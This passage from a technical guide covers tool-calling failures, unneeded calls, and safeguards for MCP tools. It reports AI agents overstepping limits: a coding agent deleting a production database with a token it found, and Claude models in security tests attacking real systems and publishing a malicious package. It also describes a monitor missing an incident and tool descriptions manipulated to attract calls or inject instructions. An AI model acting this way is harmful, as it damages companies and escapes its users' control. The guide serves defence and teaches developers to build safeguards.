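2. Run the logged call by hand, then a call that is certainly correct. If the correct call fails as well, the fault lies in the server.
3. Correct the definition and rerun the same tasks several times. If the mistake disappears, the definition caused it.
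4. Run the same tasks with another model. If only one model makes the mistake, that model is probably at fault.

Xiong and colleagues' experiment supports the third and fourth checks. They began with 600 correct runs for each of four models, altered one input at a time in 15 ways and recorded what went wrong. The table gives the share of runs with the failure listed in the second column.

| Change | Failure | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-Plus | ToolLLaMA-v2 |
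|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the last value from the request | Value doesn't fit the task | 58.8% | 50.5% | 44.3% | 55.2% |
| Give a wrong type in the definition | Wrong type or format | 23.2% | 24.0% | 20.5% | 21.5% |
| Remove the descriptions of required parameters | Missing argument | 9.7% | 15.3% | 5.3% | 22.2% |
| Put the result's field names in underscore style | Value doesn't fit the task | 18.8% | 19.3% | 9.0% | 0.8% |

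A wrong type in the definition misled all four models to about the same extent, probably because they followed it. By contrast, the rate of invented argument names stayed below 4% whatever the researchers changed, which suggests a fault in the model. In the last row, almost a fifth of two models' runs went wrong after a change that shouldn't matter, to the style of field names. Some of those runs might have failed with no change at all, so a single rerun proves little.

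A call can fail because of the server even when the model works and the tool definition is good. *Repairing Model Context Protocol Software* (Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) studied 221 problems that developers had reported and fixed in MCP servers. Some servers advertised a schema that didn't match their code. Others lacked a setting or file they needed to start. A local server may send its messages through standard output, where programs normally print logs, so a stray log line can corrupt a message. One repair in the study included removing an extra comma from a configuration example. The study covers only reported problems, so it doesn't show what share of failed calls servers cause.

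Here is a made-up log from the hotel's agent, with some arguments left out:

```json
{"step": 1, "tool": "find_customer", "arguments": {"name": "Ana Ruiz"}, "result": {"customer_id": "C-204"}}
{"step": 2, "tool": "book_room", "arguments": {"customer_id": "C-204", "hotel_id": "H-0001", "nights": 2}, "result": {"error": "Unknown hotel"}}
```

The model called `book_room` too early, although the error suggests a wrong value. The hotel ID it passed, `H-0001`, appears in no message or earlier result, and the model never called `search_hotels`. If the same call works when made by hand with `H-0412`, the server is fine. The next thing to check is the definition, which should explain that hotel IDs come from `search_hotels`. If it already does, and other models run the search first, the problem is the model.

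Software can do part of this check before a call runs. The function below returns any identifier that appears in neither the user's messages nor the tool results:

```python
def unknown_ids(arguments, id_fields, history):
    return [
        field for field in id_fields
        if arguments.get(field) and arguments[field] not in history
    ]
```

The `history` text should leave out the tool definitions. Otherwise, a model that copies the example `H-0412` from a description would pass the check. The check works for identifiers and phone numbers, but not for dates, which the model often has to convert from the user's words.

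### From symptom to remedy

| Symptom in the log | Likely cause | First remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The model answers without a call | The definition wasn't in the prompt, or doesn't cover such requests | Check that the tool was loaded, then describe when to use it |
| The call names an unknown tool | The model remembers the name from training | Return an error that lists the available tools |
| The model picks a similar tool | Two descriptions overlap | Explain in each description when to use the other tool, or remove one |
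| A required argument is missing | The schema doesn't mark it as required, or strict mode is off | Mark it as required and turn on strict mode |
| The call contains optional values that nobody asked for | The description doesn't explain when to leave the field empty | Add that explanation, or remove the field |
| The tool rejects a type or format | The schema and the code disagree, or strict mode is off | Compare the schema with the code, then turn on strict mode |
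| A value appears nowhere earlier, and only the user knows it | The model guessed | Tell the model to ask, and block unknown values |
| A value appears nowhere earlier, and another tool supplies it | The model called too early | Name the source tool in the field's description |
| A value appears earlier but belongs to something else | The model lost track of its results | Repeat the current values in each result |
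| A correct call fails when run by hand | The server's code or settings are faulty | Repair the server before changing the definition |
| Messages arrive garbled or the server won't start | Logs are mixed with messages, or a setting or file is missing | Send logs to standard error and check the start-up settings |
| The model reports success, but nothing changed | The result shows only that the tool ran | Return what changed, including a count of zero |

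## Preventing unnecessary and harmful calls

A call can be well formed and run without an error but still be a mistake, because the task didn't need it or the user hadn't authorised it. An unneeded weather lookup wastes only a little time and money, but an unauthorised refund or deletion can do lasting damage.

### How often models make unneeded calls

BFCL tests abstention by offering a model only functions that are irrelevant to the request. In Verma's tests of small open models, Qwen3-8B abstained in 91.5% of these cases, Llama-3.1-8B in 79.0% and Mistral-7B in only 46.0%. Llama and Mistral had scored almost the same for writing correct calls, so that score did not predict the difference in abstention. A high abstention score can also result from a scoring failure. A fourth model appeared to abstain in 97.5% of cases only because the scoring program couldn't read its calls.

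Larger models have the same problem. Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) found in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* that leading models abstained from calling a tool in 80.2% of BFCL's irrelevant cases on average, and open models in 62.5%. They also let models use tools on school mathematics problems. They counted a problem as easy for a model if the model solved it without tools in at least four of eight attempts.

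| Model | Easy problems, no tools | Easy, with tools | Hard problems, no tools | Hard, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.3% | 95.0% | 11.2% | 17.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.0% | 86.5% | 11.9% | 62.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 71.0% | 72.8% | 23.4% | 68.5% |

Tools helped greatly with some hard problems but made two of the three models worse at easy ones. Gemini 3 Pro made almost as many calls per easy problem (0.86) as per hard problem (0.88). Sorting problems into easy and hard by each model's own results exaggerates both effects, because a problem that a model failed by bad luck counts as hard, and the model would probably do better on any second try. But luck is unlikely to explain all of Gemini's 11-point drop on easy problems.

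A model may call an irrelevant tool because values in the request happen to fit the tool's arguments. *Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?* (2026) reports that wrong calls increase substantially as this fit improves. For example, a question about the tides in Lisbon on 3 April contains the place and date that a hotel booking tool needs.

### When an unused tool spoils the answer

A tool can do harm even if the model never calls it. Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Get in the Way*, asked six models 500 simple questions, with and without a tool from the same subject area that couldn't answer them. The models answered 98.2% of the questions correctly without the tool and 63.5% with it. The last column of the table shows the effect of adding an instruction to the system prompt.

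| Model | Correct, no tool | Correct, unneeded tool | Called the tool | Correct, tool and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4% | 23.4% | 7.8% | 64.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 59.4% | 19.4% | 93.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 65.6% | 26.0% | 93.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 95.8% | 94.6% | 2.4% | 95.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6% | 100.0% | 16.0% | 97.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8% | 38.0% | 76.0% | 83.6% |

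Flash-Lite could identify an anemometer when it had no tools, but when it had a weather tool, it replied that it could only provide weather information. An abstention test would count this as a success because the model made no tool call, so developers should also check whether the model answered the question. All six models are fairly old, and newer ones may behave more like Grok.

The instruction tells the model that tools are optional and don't limit what it may answer, and that it should answer directly if no tool fits. This raised the average from 63.5% to 88.0%. Paturi and colleagues warn that the instruction can make models do worse on questions that do need the tool. On those questions, gpt-oss-20b's rate of calling the tool fell from 94.4% to 72.4%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct answers fell from 95.4% to 86.8%. But Llama's correct answers rose from 35.0% to 87.2%, and the average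 across the six models rose from 79.7% to 88.2%. The instruction is therefore worth trying, as long as the developer tests both kinds of question.

### Reducing unneeded calls

Forceful wording can cause unneeded calls. *Official Claude Prompting*, by prosperinai, quotes a warning from Anthropic's prompting guide that prompts written to make older models use tools more may make Claude Opus 4.5 overuse them. The suggested fix is to replace "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when..." with "Use this tool when...".

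A description can also limit when the model should call a tool. For `get_weather`, it might include "Only for current conditions. Answer general questions about weather without it." Paturi and colleagues tested a system prompt, not descriptions, but the models in their study did worst when the tool's purpose was closest to the question, so excluding related questions like these is sensible.

Discouraging tool calls in general works less well. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports that Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks by default. Prompts that discouraged tool use reduced calls on easy tasks, but also on hard tasks that needed them. Asking the model to reason before acting lowered its accuracy from 83.1% to 47.9%, because it described calls without making them.

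Training can target unneeded calls more precisely. Zeng and colleagues found that when training rewards only correct answers, models learn to make more calls, up to 65% more by the end of training. When the reward also included efficiency, unneeded calls fell by 66.7% in a small model and 60.7% in a larger one, without a loss of accuracy. In a separate experiment, training a model to prefer correct solutions with few calls over those with many cut its tool use by 82.8% and slightly improved its accuracy. These results come from mathematics, where it is easy to check whether the model could have solved a problem without tools.

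Most developers who use a hosted model can't retrain it this way. They can still leave a tool out of a request when it isn't needed, so the model can't call it.

### A deleted database

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, whose software runs car rental businesses. The company's founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the deletion caused a 30-hour outage.

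PocketOS kept the database with Railway, a hosting company. Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. While trying to fix something unrelated, the agent found an access token on the user's computer and sent Railway's API a request to delete a storage volume. Nobody had asked for a deletion. Railway offers tokens that work for only one project, but this one covered the whole account. The API deleted the volume at once, although the same action on Railway's website had a 48-hour delay. Early reports said the backups were lost too, but according to Abdelwahab they only appeared to be, and Railway recovered the data.

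No tool definition could have prevented this, nor could a confirmation step in Railway's MCP server, because the agent called the API directly instead of using a tool made for deleting volumes. A narrower token might have blocked the request, and the 48-hour delay that Railway has since added to its API would have made the deletion reversible. Railway also claims that an agent can't "go rogue" through its MCP server, because the server has a fixed set of tools. That claim is too strong, since an agent can misuse a permitted tool or, as happened here, bypass the server.

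When Crane asked why it had deleted the data, the agent wrote, "I guessed instead of verifying," according to the Freedom of the Press Foundation. The agent gave this explanation after the fact, so it is weak evidence of what caused the call. The agent also wrote that it had violated every principle it was given. If that is accurate, written rules against such actions did not prevent the call.

### A security test that reached real systems

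In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. In each test, a model had to retrieve secret text from a fictional target. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner.

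In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, probably all of them security companies' automatic scanners. One leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter that company's live database. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target.

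Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that the internet it had reached was simulated. Anthropic later showed the tool results, one at a time, to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised only about 1% of them as signs of a real system. In July, Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but after this analysis it concluded that the models had also reasoned with a bias towards continuing and had acted recklessly.

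The setup had several faults besides the open connection. The prompts contained a false statement about the environment and didn't specify which systems the models could attack. At least two of the models also had no way to abandon a test that had gone wrong. Anthropic replayed parts of the incidents to see what would have helped:

- A reminder to touch only the systems named in the task stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays if it came immediately before the next action. If it came three turns earlier, it stopped the model in only 40%.
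- When a tool result stated unambiguously that the host was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so.
- An internal research model had gone looking for other systems after its target shut down. When Anthropic gave it a command for ending a broken test without penalty, it used the command every time within four turns of the shutdown.

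These results suggest two useful additions to an agent's tools. Every tool response can include a field such as `"environment": "production"`, which reminds the model at each step which environment it is working in. The agent can also have a tool for reporting that it cannot finish. Both still depend on the model to act on the information.

Anthropic believes that isolating the tests from the internet, as intended, would have prevented all four incidents. But some agents need the internet to do their work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 had internet access by design and also took unauthorised actions. In a simulated version of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos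 5.1. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to carry out an attack.

### Building safeguards into a tool

A shop's refund tool can enforce its most important rules in code:

```python
def refund_order(order_id, amount_eur):
    order = shop.get_order(order_id, customer=session.customer_id)
    if not 0 < amount_eur <= order.total_eur - order.refunded_eur:
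        return {"error": "The amount must be above zero and no more than the unrefunded balance."}
    if not ask_user(f"Refund {amount_eur} euros for order {order_id}?"):
        return {"status": "declined by the user"}
    payments.refund(order_id, amount_eur)
    return {"status": "refunded", "amount_eur": amount_eur}
```

For a refund, the model supplies the order number and amount, while the application supplies the customer's identity so that the model can't refund somebody else's order. The `ask_user` function opens a dialog that only the user can answer. A `confirmed` argument in the schema would be a much weaker safeguard, because the model could set it to true without the user's approval.

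The user should see what a call will do before approving it. Model Context Protocol recommends showing users the inputs of a call before sending it, which can also help them notice private data that the model is about to send to an outside server. For larger changes, the tool can prepare a preview. Railway's website, for instance, collects changes into a list that the user can review, edit or discard before anything takes effect. Users may approve calls without reading them if asked too often, so developers should require confirmation only for calls that spend money, send messages or destroy something.

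Separate tools for reading and writing make harmful calls easier to prevent. The application can run `get_order` automatically but ask the user before running `refund_order`. It can also leave out every writing tool when the task only requires finding information. GitHub's MCP server has a read-only mode, which about 17% of its users turn on. An MCP server can also list only the tools that the user's credentials permit, but it still has to check permission on every call, because a model may call a tool that isn't on the list.

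Credentials should follow the same division. A token for looking up orders shouldn't be able to issue refunds, just as a database account can be limited to reading certain tables. Broader tokens must be stored where the agent can't read them. Otherwise, an agent with a shell can find and use them, as the one at PocketOS did.

### MCP annotations

An MCP server can attach annotations to a tool that describe its risks. Model Context Protocol (2026) explains the four main ones:

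| Annotation | Meaning if true | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy something, not only add to it | True |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments is safe | False |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside systems or content | True |

By default, a tool without annotations counts as risky. An application might run a read-only tool without asking the user, show a warning before running a destructive one, and retry a failed call only if doing so can't cause a duplicate payment.

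Annotations are only claims by the server's author. A dishonest author can mark a tool as read-only even if it deletes files. The specification therefore requires applications to treat annotations as untrusted unless they trust the server. A company can base its rules on annotations from its own servers, but its applications should still ask for confirmation before calling tools on an unknown server, regardless of their annotations.

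Annotations also can't capture the risks of combining tools. Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that can read private data, encounter untrusted content and send information out. A tool that searches email may be harmless by itself, but not if the agent can also send messages and open web pages that contain hidden instructions. An application can reduce this risk by blocking outgoing messages, or asking the user to approve them, once the agent has read untrusted content.

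### Which safeguards depend on the model

| Safeguard | Does it depend on the model's cooperation? | What else can make it fail |
|---|---|---|
| A rule in the prompt or description | Yes | Other text in the prompt contradicts it |
| A label such as "production" in each result | Yes | The label is wrong |
| A tool for abandoning the task | Yes | The prompt penalises its use |
| Annotations | No, if the application acts on them | The server lies |
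| Confirmation by the user | No, if the application enforces it | The user approves without reading |
| Narrow credentials | No | The agent finds a broader token |
| Network isolation | No | Somebody configures it incorrectly |
| Delayed deletion | No | Nobody notices before the delay ends |

Some applications have another model check each call before it runs. This doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation, but the checking model can make mistakes. Anthropic tested its checks on the three incidents it had studied in depth. The check that blocks dangerous actions in products such as Claude Code would have stopped two of them. Another check, which reads the agent's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated.

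### Descriptions written to attract calls

A description from an outside MCP server becomes part of the prompt, so the model may obey instructions in it. *ToolTweak* (Sneh, Yan and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that found such a description can change how a model uses other tools and cause it to leak private messages. Somebody should therefore review a server's definitions before an application connects to it, and again whenever the definitions change.

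A description can also manipulate a model without a hidden command, through promotional claims that attract calls without making the tool any better. Honest improvements help the model choose the tool when it fits the task. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, offered models two identical tools and added promotional claims to one description. With several claims combined, GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B used the edited tool more than 11 times as often as the original. Some claims worked on GPT-4.1 but had almost no effect on Qwen.

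The order of the tools also mattered. When both descriptions were the same, GPT-4.1 correctly used the first tool in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. Faghih and colleagues therefore tested every pair in both orders. Because the tools were identical, editing the descriptions hardly affected how often the models made a correct call. But in a real marketplace, the promoted tool could be worse, more expensive or malicious.

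Sneh and colleagues tested groups of five real services that could do the same job. They had a model repeatedly revise one tool's name and description, using the tool's share of calls as feedback. The tool's average share rose from about 20% to between 34% and 82%, depending on the model that chose the tools. A fixed promotional text did better with five of the six models, so an attacker doesn't need a sophisticated method.

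As a defence, the researchers had a model rewrite all the descriptions in neutral language. This table shows the edited tool's share of calls for three of the six models:

| Model | Revised by a model | After neutral rewriting | Fixed promotional text | After neutral rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 81.6% | 48.6% | 68.6% | 30.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.6% | 63.3% | 76.4% | 37.5% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 50.7% | 32.7% | 89.4% | 22.7% |

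Rewriting removed most of the effect of the fixed text but less of the effect of the model's revisions. One reason may be that it left the tools' names unchanged, and names also influenced the choice. When the attacker could adapt to the defence, the tool's share rose again, to 59.7% with DeepSeek.

The researchers also tried to detect manipulated descriptions by measuring how predictable their wording was to a language model. Manipulated and ordinary descriptions had almost the same range of scores, so no simple cut-off could separate them. The results therefore don't support the paper's abstract, which presents this method as a defence that reduces bias. Combining the score with the description's length separated the two groups better, but the researchers didn't build a working filter from this.

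With only a few outside tools, a developer can choose one service for each job and write its name and description by hand, so the server's promotional text never reaches the model. The application then translates the model's calls into the server's own names.
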